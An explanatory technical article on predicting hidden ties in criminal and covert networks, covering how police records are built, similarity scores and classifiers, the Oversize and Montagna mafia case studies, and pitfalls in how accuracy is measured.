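# Predicting Hidden Ties in Criminal Networks: Methods, Accuracy, Targeting and Civil Liberties

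## How criminal networks are recorded and what the record leaves out

Link prediction in criminal networks uses statistics to estimate which people in a police or intelligence file are probably connected, even though the file records no tie between them. Police build these files from phone taps, surveillance, arrests and bank records, and analysts increasingly treat the result as a network (also called a graph), meaning a set of people and the recorded ties between pairs of them. A covert network is one whose members try to hide their ties. Every prediction method starts from the ties already on file, so its results depend heavily on what those ties are.

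A file on five people might record five ties: Ana has phoned Bruno and Carla, Bruno and Carla were arrested together, Carla once met Davi, and Davi has sent money to Elena. A person's degree is the number of ties that person has, so Carla has degree 3, Ana, Bruno and Davi have degree 2, and Elena has degree 1. A network's density is the number of ties divided by the number of possible pairs. There are $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs among $n$ people, so these five people form ten pairs and the density is one half.

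Real case files record ties between only a small share of the possible pairs. *Link Prediction in Criminal Networks* (Berlusconi, Calderoni and colleagues, 2016) uses the records of Operation Oversize, an Italian investigation of a group in the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. The network has 182 people, who have 2.7 ties each on average, though the best-connected person has 32. Its 247 ties cover 1.5% of the possible pairs. The remaining 16,224 pairs have no recorded tie, and an investigator would like to know which of them are really in contact.

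### How a tie enters the file

In Oversize, a tie means that police intercepted at least one phone call between two people and thought it relevant at first glance. Each tie represents between 1 and 52 calls. Some calls have little to do with organised crime. For example, one man called several dealers to buy small quantities of drugs for himself or others but took no part in the trafficking. The investigation had somewhat more than 50 targets, so most of the 182 people in the network were never its main suspects.

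The network also shrinks as the case moves through the courts. The arrest warrant contains 189 of the 247 ties and the judgment only 113, which leaves 93 people with no ties. Berlusconi and colleagues found that the ties missing from the warrant were based on an average of 1.6 calls each, compared with about 4 for the whole wiretap network. An analyst who starts from the judgment therefore sees only the ties that lawyers and judges selected for a trial.

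Records from different sources can differ even more than records from different stages of one case. Rostami and Mondani (2015), in *The Complexity of Crime Network Data*, compared three police sources on one Stockholm street gang with 31 current and former members. A tie was a presumed line of command in the intelligence assessments, an observation by officers in the surveillance register, and a suspicion that two people had committed the same offence in the criminal records. The surveillance network has 234 people and 315 ties, and the co-offending network, drawn from the criminal records, has 311 people and 409 ties. Both include associates from outside the gang, but only 64 people appear in both. Merging the two networks gives 676 ties, so they share only 48.

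Police intelligence placed three men at the top of the gang. One of them had no surveillance ties, yet he had the highest degree of any member in the co-offending network. Three other members were among the most heavily observed but had no recorded co-offences. Rostami and Mondani concluded that the surveillance data reflected police operations more than the structure of the gang. They trusted the co-offending data more, though they noted that some suspects are innocent. Informants also leave gaps, because an officer who relies on one sees only the part of the group that the informant can see.

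Shared investigations are another common source of recorded ties. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability* (da Cunha and Gonçalves, 2018) presents an anonymised network from a working database of the Brazilian Federal Police. It covers 23,666 of the 166,105 people on file. Two people have a tie if a federal officer filed an intelligence report stating that both took part in matters under the same investigation. The officers' methods are classified, many of the people have no conviction, and the police treated all ties as the same kind.

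In *Machine Learning Partners in Criminal Networks*, Lopes, da Cunha and colleagues (2022) later obtained the police's own classification of the 17,827 ties in the largest connected part of this network. Of these, 54% were purely criminal and 22% were mixed, as when two brothers are under investigation together. The other 24%, roughly 4,300, were non-criminal ties to relatives, friends and other personal contacts whom officers had come across during their investigations. Anyone who had only the 2018 version of the data could not have told which ties were non-criminal.

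A tie can also represent bank transfers. For a Brazilian money-laundering case, Lopes and colleagues linked any two people or companies with a transaction between their accounts, regardless of its direction or amount. *Deep Learning Criminal Networks* (2023) uses the same case, with 1,126 people and companies, and labels each tie with the total sum exchanged.

Distinctions such as the one between members and associates are easily lost when researchers pass data on. *Criminal networks analysis in missing data scenarios through graph distances*, a 2021 paper, reuses the Stockholm surveillance network and describes all 234 people in it as gang members, although about 200 of them were associates by the original count.

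### Ties from shared events

Often the only record is a list of names for each case, with nothing to show which individuals had contact with each other. Researchers studying political corruption mostly use such lists, which volunteers and academics compile from press reports. To build a network, they link every pair of people in a case, so a case with 10 people yields 45 ties and a case with 20 yields 190.

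Large cases soon dominate. The Brazilian corruption network covers 65 scandals, 404 people and 3,549 ties. Prates, Pessa and colleagues (2026), in *Bipartite structure and dynamics of political corruption networks*, report that its largest scandal involved 47 people. That one scandal accounts for 1,081 ties, or 30% of the network. The effect is visible in the average degrees of the networks described so far:

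| Network | What a tie records | People | Ties | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversize, wiretap stage (Berlusconi and colleagues) | Intercepted calls | 182 | 247 | 2.7 |
| Stockholm gang (Rostami and Mondani) | Surveillance observations | 234 | 315 | 2.7 |
| Stockholm gang (Rostami and Mondani) | Suspicion of the same offence | 311 | 409 | 2.6 |
| Brazilian Federal Police (da Cunha and Gonçalves) | An officer's report of joint involvement | 23,666 | 35,913 | 3.0 |
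| Brazilian corruption (Lopes and colleagues) | Presence in the same scandal | 404 | 3,549 | 17.6 |
| Spanish corruption (Lopes and colleagues) | Presence in the same scandal | 2,695 | 27,545 | 20.4 |

Much of the sevenfold difference between corrupt politicians and drug traffickers in the last two rows probably comes from the rule for drawing ties, not from politicians having more accomplices. Someone who appears only in the 47-person scandal gets a degree of 46, while someone who takes part in six schemes, each with four new partners, gets a degree of 24 and looks less important. Prates and colleagues therefore treat people and cases as two kinds of node, in what is called a bipartite network, and count how many cases each person joined. The average is only 1.21 in Brazil and 1.16 in Spain, so most people owe all their ties to a single case.

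The same method can produce ties where the data contain no direct contact. In *Bipartite Network Model for Inferring Hidden Ties in Crime Data*, Isah, Neagu and Trundle (2015) took records of confirmed counterfeits from a public database of medicine tests, linked each manufacturer to its products, and then joined any two manufacturers that shared a product. The largest connected group had 9 manufacturers and 19 ties. They did the same for sellers of painkillers on Evolution, a darknet market that shut down in 2015, and got 952 ties among 102 sellers.

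These inferred ties may not exist. Two sellers of the same painkiller may be partners, or competitors who have never communicated. For the medicines, Isah and colleagues assumed that every manufacturer with a counterfeited product was a rogue, but a counterfeiter may well put an honest firm's name on the box. They did not compare the inferred ties with known relationships in either case. Their model is best treated as a way to generate leads from data that does not record ties directly.

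### Three kinds of gap

Among the five people in the small example, Ana and Davi might meet every week without anyone noticing. They would then have a hidden tie, which is a relation that exists but is absent from the record. A sixth person, Farid, might supply the whole group and appear nowhere in the file. Bruno and Elena might be strangers today but start working together next spring, in which case their tie has not formed yet.

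Hidden ties are common because people under investigation change phones and SIM cards, and may keep a separate line for calls to senior members. The record can also leave out people entirely, because investigators have to draw the boundary of a case somewhere and a mafia boss may avoid direct involvement in crimes to stay outside it. *In the Shadow of Silence* (Januar, Gallagher and Koskinen, 2025) points out that drawing a network implicitly assumes a complete list of people. It calls this a strong assumption but adopts it because it regards the problem of people missing from the record as intractable.

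A blank in a police file is also ambiguous. If the file shows no tie between Ana and Davi, officers may have watched both and seen no contact, or they may never have watched either. Januar and colleagues represent a covert network with two tables, one for whether each pair has a tie and one for whether anybody observed that pair. A police file normally contains only the first. *The Game is the Game* (2025) recovers part of the second table for one investigation by separating people under surveillance from those who entered the file only through association with them. It then adds possible missing ties, taking that distinction into account, and checks how much the ranking of important people changes.

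Link prediction ranks or classifies unconnected pairs by how likely they are to be connected. The five-person file has five such pairs, including Ana–Davi and Bruno–Elena, so a method can score both. It cannot score any pair involving Farid, because he is not in the file. Link prediction can therefore help with hidden and future ties, but not with people missing from the file. A high score also does not show whether a tie is hidden or still to come. Ana and Davi may already be in contact, they may be about to meet, or the prediction may be wrong.

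### Early work

Interest in applying these ideas to terrorism grew after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells*, Krebs (2002), a consultant who normally mapped business organisations, mapped the 19 hijackers using newspaper reports and, later, a US indictment. Krebs graded ties by the time two people had spent together. A tie was strong if they had lived or trained together, moderate if they had travelled together or attended the same meetings, and weak if they had only a single transaction or an occasional meeting. The map based on trusted prior contacts has 27 ties among 171 possible pairs, a density of 16%. (Krebs's table gives 54 out of 342 because it counts every pair twice.) The average distance between two hijackers was 4.75 steps. Adding six ties from documented meetings, such as one in Las Vegas, cut this to 2.79.

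The strongest ties on Krebs's map came from school, family and training camps in Afghanistan. The hijackers rarely used them in the United States, and most came to light only after the attack. This is a severe case of the hidden-tie problem, but Krebs did not try to predict anything. The names were already public, and once investigators had them, they found the connections quickly. An extended version of the map, which includes accomplices and other contacts, has 37 people. Krebs cautioned that contact with a terrorist "does not prove guilt – but it does invite investigation".

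Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, two computer scientists with no criminal data, gave the general problem its standard statement in *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks* (2004), the full version of a 2003 conference paper. They asked which ties would appear in a network by a later time, given the network at an earlier time. They trained on physicists who wrote papers together in 1994–1996 and tried to predict new collaborations in 1997–1999. They left out anyone without at least three papers in each period, reasoning that it makes no sense to predict ties for people absent from the data. Their best result was right for only about 16% of the predicted pairs, though random guessing did far worse. They mentioned hidden ties as a possible application, citing Krebs's map. They posed the same question about future ties in the journal version, *The Link-Prediction Problem for Social Networks*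 (2007).

*Hierarchical structure and the prediction of missing links in networks* (Clauset, Moore and Newman, 2008) presents a method for predicting ties that already exist but that nobody has observed. One of its three test networks was a map of terrorist associations credited to Krebs. The method sorts people into groups within groups, like a family tree, and gives each branching point a probability that people on its two sides have a tie. Because many different trees fit the data about equally well, the method samples a large number of them, averages the probabilities for each pair with no observed tie, and ranks the pairs from highest average to lowest.

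To test the method, Clauset and colleagues deleted some known ties and checked whether it ranked the deleted pairs above pairs that had never had a tie. It did so far more often than chance in all three networks. With half the ties deleted, the top-ranked pair was still about ten times as likely to be connected as a random pair. Counting shared contacts also worked well on the terrorist network. The terrorist network result came from an experiment on a map that Krebs had drawn after the event, and the experiment assumed that every recorded tie was real. Ties were also deleted uniformly at random, whereas members of a covert network hide some ties much more carefully than others.

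## Scoring a pair of people by the contacts they share

The simplest link prediction methods use only the list of ties, and they score each unconnected pair from the ties around it. In the five-person file, Ana and Davi both have a tie to Carla, while Bruno and Elena have no contact in common. Most people would guess that Ana and Davi are more likely to know each other than Bruno and Elena are, and the standard scores quantify that guess.

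### Six scores and their assumptions

Write $\Gamma(x)$ for the set of people tied to person $x$, and $k_x$ for the degree of $x$. The common neighbours score counts the people tied to both members of a pair:

$$\text{CN}(x,y)=|\Gamma(x)\cap\Gamma(y)|$$

Scoring a pair by shared contacts assumes that mutual contacts bring people together. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg reasoned that two scientists with many colleagues in common move in similar circles and so are more likely to meet.

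The Jaccard coefficient divides that count by the number of people tied to at least one of the two:

$$\text{J}(x,y)=\frac{|\Gamma(x)\cap\Gamma(y)|}{|\Gamma(x)\cup\Gamma(y)|}$$

This approach assumes that what matters is the proportion of the pair's contacts that they share, so three mutual contacts count for more between two people who know five others each than between two who know fifty each.

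The Adamic-Adar score gives each shared contact $z$ a weight that falls as the degree of $z$ rises:

$$\text{AA}(x,y)=\sum_{z\in\Gamma(x)\cap\Gamma(y)}\frac{1}{\log k_z}$$

Adamic and Adar devised this score to judge whether two personal home pages were related, on the principle that a rare shared feature is stronger evidence than a common one. When the score is applied to people, the principle rests on their limited time. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) explains that a hub, meaning someone with very many ties, cannot introduce all of their contacts to each other.

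Resource allocation uses the same idea with a steeper discount. Zhou, Lü and Zhang (2009), in *Predicting Missing Links via Local Information*, imagined that each shared contact has one unit of some resource and divides it equally among all their ties. The score is the amount that passes from one member of the pair to the other:

$$\text{RA}(x,y)=\sum_{z\in\Gamma(x)\cap\Gamma(y)}\frac{1}{k_z}$$

Preferential attachment is the product of the two people's degrees, $\text{PA}(x,y)=k_x k_y$, regardless of how many contacts they share. It is based on the assumption that people who already have many ties are the most likely to gain more.

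The Katz score counts every route between two people, including routes through several intermediaries:

$$\text{Katz}(x,y)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty}\beta^{\ell}\,w_\ell(x,y)$$

Here $w_\ell(x,y)$ is the number of routes with $\ell$ steps, and $\beta$ is a small positive number that makes long routes count for less. The assumption is that influence and information pass along chains of people but weaken at each step. The sum is finite only if $\beta$ is smaller than $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair with a tie and a 0 for every other pair.

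Now take two people with degrees 4 and 5 who share three contacts, and let those contacts have degrees 2, 4 and 10.

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | three shared contacts | 3 |
| Jaccard | 3 / (4 + 5 − 3) | 0.5 |
| Adamic-Adar | 1/ln 2 + 1/ln 4 + 1/ln 10 | about 2.60 |
| Resource allocation | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/10 | 0.85 |
| Preferential attachment | 4 × 5 | 20 |

The scores are on different scales, so comparing 20 with 0.85 is meaningless. Only the order in which each score ranks the pairs matters, so any base can be used for the logarithm in Adamic-Adar. The contact with degree 2 knows nobody outside the pair and contributes 0.5 of the 0.85 in resource allocation. That score gives this contact five times as much weight as the one with degree 10, compared with about 3.3 times as much under Adamic-Adar.

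The Katz score depends on the rest of the network, but the three shared contacts contribute $3\beta^2$. With $\beta=0.05$ that is 0.0075, or 0.0025 per contact. Each three-step route adds 0.000125, so 20 of them add as much as one shared contact.

The scores rank pairs differently even on the five-person file. Ana–Davi, Bruno–Davi and Carla–Elena each have one common neighbour, so counting common neighbours ranks them equally. Resource allocation ranks Carla–Elena highest because their shared contact, Davi, has only two ties. Katz ranks Carla–Elena below the other two pairs because each of those also has a three-step route. Preferential attachment also ranks Carla–Elena last, but because Elena has only one tie.

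### How far shared contacts can go

Any pair without a shared contact scores zero on common neighbours, Jaccard, Adamic-Adar and resource allocation, so these measures miss many real ties. In the physics data that Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg used, 71% to 83% of new collaborations, depending on the field, were between people with no previous co-author in common. Even among pairs who shared a co-author, few new collaborations followed. In condensed-matter physics, only 190 of the 5,145 pairs who shared a co-author but had not worked together went on to collaborate.

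Common neighbours did 18 to 47 times better than random guessing across the five fields, while preferential attachment did 5 to 15 times better. Ranking pairs by shared contacts therefore produces a short list on which real ties are much more common than elsewhere, but it leaves out most real ties.

Many pairs also get the same score, so they can't be ranked against each other. In a map of internet routers with more than ten million pairs, Zhou and colleagues found that 99.59% of pairs had no common neighbour and that 91% of the rest had exactly one. They suggested separating pairs with equal scores by adding a very small weight for three-step routes, which amounts to a Katz score cut off after three steps.

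### Predicting ties in the Oversize case

Berlusconi and colleagues applied these scores to the Oversize wiretap network after the case had closed. They had no list of hidden ties to check against, so they began with the ties that police and courts had discarded as the case went on. They argued that if discarded ties had some distinctive feature, important ties that police had missed should have the opposite feature.

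The ties missing from the arrest warrant had an average betweenness of 301, compared with 249 for the whole network. A tie's betweenness is roughly the number of shortest routes between other people that run along it. The researchers had expected low values because they first guessed that the discarded ties were redundant.

Shared contacts worked better. Two people with a tie in the wiretap network shared 0.79 contacts on average, compared with 0.40 for the 58 ties missing from the warrant and 0.46 for the 134 missing from the judgment. Berlusconi and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets of ties of the same size, and fewer than 1% had an average as low. They concluded that a tie between people with few shared contacts tends to be marginal, and that two people with many shared contacts but no recorded tie probably have one that police missed.

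That last step is weaker than it looks, because the discarded ties were real. Police had recorded the calls. Ties with low scores tended to be unimportant to the prosecution, but this does not show that pairs with high scores have unrecorded ties. Prosecutors may simply have kept the ties within the core of the group, where everybody has contacts in common. A more direct argument for the method, which does not need the discarded ties, is that connected pairs in Oversize have 0.79 common neighbours on average, against 0.12 for unconnected pairs.

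The 16,224 unconnected pairs share between zero and five contacts. Requiring at least four shared contacts gives 3 predicted ties, requiring at least three gives 17, and requiring at least two gives 100. Because the score is a whole number, no threshold gives a total between these. An analyst with time to investigate 40 pairs could take the 17 that share at least three contacts, but would need another way to choose the remaining 23 from the 83 that share exactly two. Berlusconi and colleagues chose the 17 predicted ties as a compromise.

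### Checking the predictions against the court papers

They then went back to the judicial documents to look for signs that the 17 pairs had been in contact, and judged that the documents supported 16 of them. What counts as support varies a good deal:

| Predicted ties | People they join | Evidence in the court papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two drug dealers | One told another member, in a call in June 2004, of the other dealer's arrest |
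| 2 | The boss's son with another leading trafficker and with a wholesaler | Senior roles in the same group; the son and the wholesaler worked through intermediaries and lived in the same area |
| 1 | The son's brother and a fugitive broker | The son helped the fugitive while he was on the run |
| 1 | A suspect's wife and a drug dealer | Her husband bought cocaine from the dealer, and she discussed drug debts on the phone |
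| 3 | Three drug retailers, with each other | They bought from the same wholesalers in the same province |
| 3 | The same three retailers and a trafficker | They traded through the trafficker's subordinates; police never confirmed direct contact |
| 2 | That trafficker's assistant with a wholesaler and with one of the retailers | The trafficker dealt with both, in one case indirectly |
| 3 | A trafficker's younger brother and two wholesalers, all with each other | All three worked with the trafficker; police recorded no conversations or meetings among them |
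| 1 | A recruiter and a wholesaler | None |

Only the June 2004 call is evidence about the two people themselves, and it shows that one man knew about the other's arrest, not that he talked to him. For most of the other pairs, the papers show that two people had similar jobs, lived near each other or had a close associate in common. Berlusconi and colleagues infer from this that they probably knew each other, which is often reasonable. But this is much weaker evidence than the intercepted call required for each tie in the original network.

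The evidence is also partly circular. The three retailers scored highly because they had ties to the same people, and the documents support the prediction because the retailers bought from the same people. These are nearly the same fact, so the documents add little evidence. The predictions are also not independent of each other. Eight of the 17 are about pairs among six people in the drug trade around Lecco, a province in northern Italy, so a mistake about how that group worked could invalidate several at once.

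The wife is the hardest case because police suspected her of some involvement, but the documents connect her to the dealer only through her husband's dealings with him. A suspect's spouse usually shares contacts with the suspect's associates, so the same reasoning would also predict a tie for a wife who knew nothing.

So the result does not establish 94% precision. Berlusconi and colleagues say that the case does not allow conclusive verification, and that the aim is to show police where to look. To learn how much the scores added, they could have searched the documents in the same way for randomly chosen pairs of core members. If most of those pairs also "probably knew each other", 16 out of 17 would be unremarkable.

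### What a reliability of 0.90 means

Berlusconi and colleagues give their 17 predictions a "reliability" of about 0.90, meaning that each predicted pair scores higher than about 90% of the ties already on file. They calculated reliability as $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of *recorded* ties with at least three common neighbours, about 0.10. A detective could easily misread the figure as a 90% chance that each predicted tie exists.

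The calculation uses no information about whether the predicted ties are real. If all 17 predictions were wrong, the reliability would still be 0.90. The reliability also rises whenever the analyst raises the threshold, whether or not the pairs above it are actually tied.

About 25 of the 247 recorded ties join people with three or more common neighbours, and 17 pairs with no recorded tie have as many. About 60% of these roughly 42 pairs have a recorded tie, compared with 1.5% of all pairs, so the score is clearly informative. How many of the 17 had a hidden tie depends on how much the police missed, which can't be determined from the file.

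### Why resource allocation chose different pairs

Before Berlusconi and colleagues tried resource allocation, it had matched or beaten common neighbours on all six networks tested by Zhou and colleagues, which included airports, political blogs and proteins. On Oversize, resource allocation with a threshold of 0.45 produced 17 predictions, as common neighbours had, but only 5 were the same. Berlusconi and colleagues found no strong evidence in the court papers for the other 12.

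The difference comes from the formula. A single shared contact who knows nobody else gives a pair a score of 0.5, and the highest score of any unconnected pair in Oversize is about 0.625. Four shared contacts with ten ties each give only 0.4, which is below the threshold. The 12 pairs had just one or two common neighbours, while the pairs at the top of the common neighbours list had four or five.

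In one of the 12 pairs, both people had many contacts, and a third man, labelled n149, connected them. Berlusconi and colleagues suggest that he was a broker between two parts of the group. If so, the two had no direct tie because he passed things between them. Resource allocation is based on the idea that a person with few ties has time to introduce their contacts to each other, but a broker in a drug ring may have good reasons to keep his contacts apart.

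These failures support the court-paper check, since a completely undemanding standard would have passed the 12 pairs too. However, the same researchers made and judged the predictions, and two people may have known each other even if the papers contained "no strong evidence" of it.

They also tried the Katz score. Oversize has a largest eigenvalue of 7.07, so $\beta$ must be below 0.141. For values up to 0.06, Katz gave the same 17 pairs as common neighbours, but this is weak confirmation because a small $\beta$ makes the two scores nearly the same. At 0.10 it kept 13 and replaced four with pairs from just below the cut, and the researchers found support for those too. A fourth technique, the structural perturbation method, deletes a few ties at random, reconstructs the network from the rest and ranks pairs by the average result. It gave 11 to 14 of the same 17 pairs as common neighbours.

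### Meetings and phone calls in the Montagna case

Calderoni, Catanese and colleagues (*Robust Link Prediction in Criminal Networks*, 2020) ran a more conventional experiment on Operation Montagna, an investigation of Sicilian Mafia families in the province of Messina that ended in 2007. They used a judge's detention order to build one network of meetings and another of phone calls, with 47 people appearing in both. They ran held-out tests like the one by Clauset and colleagues. They divided the known ties into ten groups, hid one group at a time, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

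The results below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true tie scores higher than a randomly chosen non-tie, and guessing would score 0.5 on average. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Meetings | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| People | 101 | 100 |
| Ties | 256 | 124 |
| Average degree | 5.07 | 2.48 |
| Average clustering coefficient | 0.656 | 0.105 |
| Common neighbours | 0.938–0.953 | 0.595–0.634 |
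| Jaccard | 0.917–0.938 | 0.570–0.623 |
| Adamic-Adar | 0.939–0.957 | 0.602–0.643 |
| Katz, β = 0.1 | 0.946–0.959 | 0.706–0.753 |
| Preferential attachment | 0.754–0.789 | 0.872–0.913 |

The best method depended on which kind of contact the police had recorded, even though the meetings and phone calls came from the same investigation and involved many of the same people. On meetings, common neighbours was close to the best score and preferential attachment was last. On phone calls, preferential attachment was first, with an AUROC of about 0.89, and common neighbours was among the worst.

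Calderoni and colleagues also report Katz results for $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.9, but these need caution. The Katz sum is finite only if $\beta$ is below the reciprocal of the network's largest eigenvalue, which is never smaller than the average degree. On the meetings network, $\beta$ therefore has to be below 0.20. Unless they rescaled $\beta$, only the results for 0.1 can match the definition of the score.

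They concluded that, in general, local scores, which use only a pair's immediate contacts, suit poorly connected networks, while scores such as Katz suit well-connected ones. Their figures do not really support this. On the phone network, Katz did better than common neighbours, Jaccard and Adamic-Adar. The only local score that did better than Katz was preferential attachment, which does not use shared contacts.

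A good ranking also doesn't determine how high a score should be to predict a tie. Calderoni and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and predicted a tie for any pair above 0.5. With this cutoff, the local scores identified almost none of the real ties, even on the meetings network. They correctly classified nearly all the pairs without ties, but in a sparse network a method can do that by predicting no ties at all.

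### Why clustering decides whether shared contacts help

A person's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of their contacts that have a tie to each other. In the five-person file, Carla's contacts are Ana, Bruno and Davi. Of the three pairs they form, only Ana and Bruno have a tie, so Carla's coefficient is one third. The average coefficient in Montagna was 0.656 for meetings and 0.105 for phone calls.

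Meetings produce high clustering because several people can attend at once. A meeting of four adds six ties to the record. If a researcher hides one tie, the two people it linked still share the other two participants as contacts, so they score at least 2 and common neighbours easily finds the tie. This test probably overstates the method's accuracy, because police who miss a meeting usually miss all six ties.

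A phone call normally joins two people, so the caller and the person called may have no other contact in common. If ten men all ring the same coordinator and never each other, common neighbours gives each of these real ties a score of zero, the same score it gives most pairs of strangers. If we simplify the score to whether a pair has any shared contact, and count equal scores as half a win, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the gap between the percentage of true ties with a shared contact and the percentage of non-ties with one. An AUROC of 0.61 needs a gap of only 22 percentage points.

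Research on other networks supports this. *Link Prediction in Complex Networks* (Feng, Zhao and Xu, 2011) reports that predictions improve markedly as clustering rises and are poor in sparse, weakly clustered networks. *On the effect of the average clustering coefficient on topology-based link prediction* (Rafiepour and Vahidipour, 2025) looks for the level of clustering at which an analyst should switch methods. It compares Jaccard with two scores based on the difference between two people's degrees, one favouring a large difference and the other a small one. Jaccard performed best on all five real networks with clustering above 0.27, and one of the degree scores performed best on all nine below 0.2.

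The two Montagna networks fall on either side of that gap, as hoped, but the rule is less helpful than it sounds for a weakly clustered network. One of the degree scores is the reciprocal of the other, so whenever one does worse than guessing, the other does better than guessing, and an analyst would have to know beforehand which to trust. On three road networks, the better of the two beat Jaccard by only about 0.01.

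The most recent test on covert networks shows a similar pattern. In *Missing Links in Public Email and Covert Networks*, Boudourides (2026) randomly hid about 30% of the ties and groups in five terrorist networks and one London gang. Common neighbours reached AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.88, and Adamic-Adar between 0.58 and 0.90. Common neighbours scored 0.88 on the network behind the 2002 Bali bombing, which has 15 people and 22 triangles (sets of three people who all have ties to each other). It scored 0.57 on the network behind the Christmas Eve bombings of 2000, which has 14 people but only 5 triangles. On the London gang, the largest of the six networks with 50 people, common neighbours scored 0.66. The terrorist networks have at most 24 ties each, so each trial on them has only a handful of hidden ties to predict.

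### Why preferential attachment did well on phone calls

Low clustering explains why common neighbours failed on the phone calls, but it does not by itself explain why preferential attachment succeeded. The power grid of the western United States, one of the networks Zhou and colleagues tested, has a clustering coefficient of 0.107, almost the same as that of the Montagna phone network. Common neighbours did about as badly on the power grid as on the phone calls, scoring 0.59, but preferential attachment scored 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

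Zhou and colleagues found that preferential attachment works when the best-connected nodes have many ties to each other and the least-connected ones have few. In a power grid, the hubs are far apart and rarely directly connected. In a mafia phone network, most calls probably involve at least one busy organiser, and the product of the two callers' degrees picks up those calls.

Some of the success comes from the test itself. Someone with 20 ties appears in 20 of the ties that a researcher might hide, while someone with one tie appears in only one. The hidden ties therefore involve well-connected people far more often than randomly chosen non-ties do, and a method can tell them apart by degree alone. Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, measured this effect by running 26 methods on 90 networks. Preferential attachment averaged 0.83 in the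 usual test and ranked 13th. When they instead chose non-ties whose members had degrees similar to those in the hidden ties, its average fell to 0.54 and it ranked last.

The drop was even larger in a network with extreme hubs. In *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs*, Novák, Rečka and colleagues (2026) studied links between 383 sites on Tor, an anonymity network, where two groups of directory sites supply about 95% of the links. Preferential attachment scored 0.976 against random non-links, but only 0.550 when they paired each hidden link with a non-link from the same site to a similarly popular target.

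Calderoni and colleagues used ordinary random non-ties, so part of the 0.89 on phone calls probably has the same origin. The ranking may still be correct, in that a busy organiser is more likely to have made any given call. But the top-ranked pairs are the people with the most recorded calls, matched with each other. Detectives already know who those people are, and in a wiretap case some of them will have the most recorded calls because police tapped their phones.

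## Training a classifier to recognise hidden ties

The scores described so far each apply one fixed formula, and a formula that did well on the Montagna meetings did badly on the phone calls. With a classifier, the analyst does not have to pick one. The classifier takes several features, which are numbers that describe a pair of people, and uses known examples to set the weight of each. Common neighbours, Adamic-Adar and the other scores can all serve as features.

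### The training procedure

The Oversize network has 247 ties and 16,224 unconnected pairs. A researcher could train a classifier on it as follows:

1. Delete 25 ties at random and keep them for the test, which leaves 222.
2. Draw 247 unconnected pairs at random as "negatives", meaning examples of people without a tie. Put 25 in the test and use 222 for training.
3. Compute the features of all 494 pairs from the network of 222 remaining ties.
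4. Fit the classifier to the 444 training pairs.
5. Score the 50 test pairs and count the correct answers. If there are enough of them, score the unconnected pairs in the full network and give investigators the top of the list.

Researchers have to delete the ties they will treat as hidden before they compute the features. The Katz score, for instance, counts the direct route between two people, so any pair whose tie is still in the network scores at least $\beta$. A classifier could then identify the "hidden" ties from scores that already include them.

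One of the simplest classifiers is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results to a constant $b$, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_mx_m)}}$$

Fitting means choosing the weights that bring $p$ close to 1 for the training ties and close to 0 for the negatives. The classifier then predicts a tie wherever $p$ is above 0.5.

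Researchers usually train on equal numbers of tied and untied pairs, because a classifier could be right on 98.5% of all the pairs in Oversize by always predicting "no tie". *Structural Analysis of Criminal Network and Predicting Hidden Links using Machine Learning* (Budur, Lee and Kong, 2015) compared training on equal and unequal numbers, using an artificial network of 10,000 nodes. Training on equal numbers gave a higher AUROC and made the error rates for ties and non-ties more alike. However, it also means that $p$ no longer estimates the chance of a tie in the real file, where ties are rare.

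### Negatives that may be real ties

Negative examples are pairs of people with no recorded tie. Some of these pairs are in contact, and the method is meant to find them, but training treats them as unconnected.

If police records miss ties at random, a classifier trained on them can still rank pairs by how likely they are to have a real tie. Suppose police record every real tie with the same probability $c$. For pairs with given features, the chance of a recorded tie is then $c$ times the chance of a real one. A classifier that perfectly estimates the chance of a recorded tie will therefore rank pairs correctly, though it will underestimate the chance of a real tie. The argument fails if police are more likely to record some people's ties than others', as they usually are.

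Mislabelled pairs are also uncommon in a random sample. If police had missed as many ties in Oversize as they recorded, about three of the 222 training negatives would be real ties. The problem is worse at the top of the ranking, where hidden ties should be concentrated. When a classifier gives a hidden tie a high score, the test counts that correct prediction as a mistake.

How researchers choose the negatives can matter much more. *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered* (Bingham, 2026) measured this on the Offshore Leaks database, which merges leaked company records, such as the Panama Papers, rather than police files. The database includes 84,172 recorded ties between companies and the people who own or benefit from them. Bingham hid all of these ties and tested whether a method could tell a company's true owner from a decoy.

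The classifier had to tell a company's true owner from a decoy. When the decoy was another owner, the AUROC was 0.577, only a little better than guessing. When the decoy had some connection to the company in the remaining records, it was 0.989. The second figure is not evidence that the classifier can recognise hidden ties, because about 76% of the true owners had no chain of ties leading to their company, and the classifier could identify them by picking the unconnected candidate.

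A subtler error is to draw the decoys from a different population than the real cases. For owners with one other recorded tie, a neural network scored 0.670 against decoys who were also owners and 0.876 against decoys drawn from everyone holding any role in a company. In the easier test, it could succeed by recognising the general traits of owners. The same mistake with a wiretap file would be to compare ties among the main suspects with random pairs from the whole file. A classifier could then do well by recognising the main suspects, without learning which of them know each other.

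### Similarity scores as features

Budur and colleagues trained their main classifier on a much larger network than most crime researchers have. It contains 1,428,002 people and organisations, including those on public sanctions lists such as the US Treasury's. Its 3,811,872 ties include involvement in the same criminal event, commercial dealings, and membership of the same organisation. The network has about a trillion possible pairs, so their sample of 3.8 million negatives covered roughly one in 270,000 of them.

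The classifier used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. It had 50 trees, each up to five levels deep. It was trained on three quarters of the pairs and tested on the rest.

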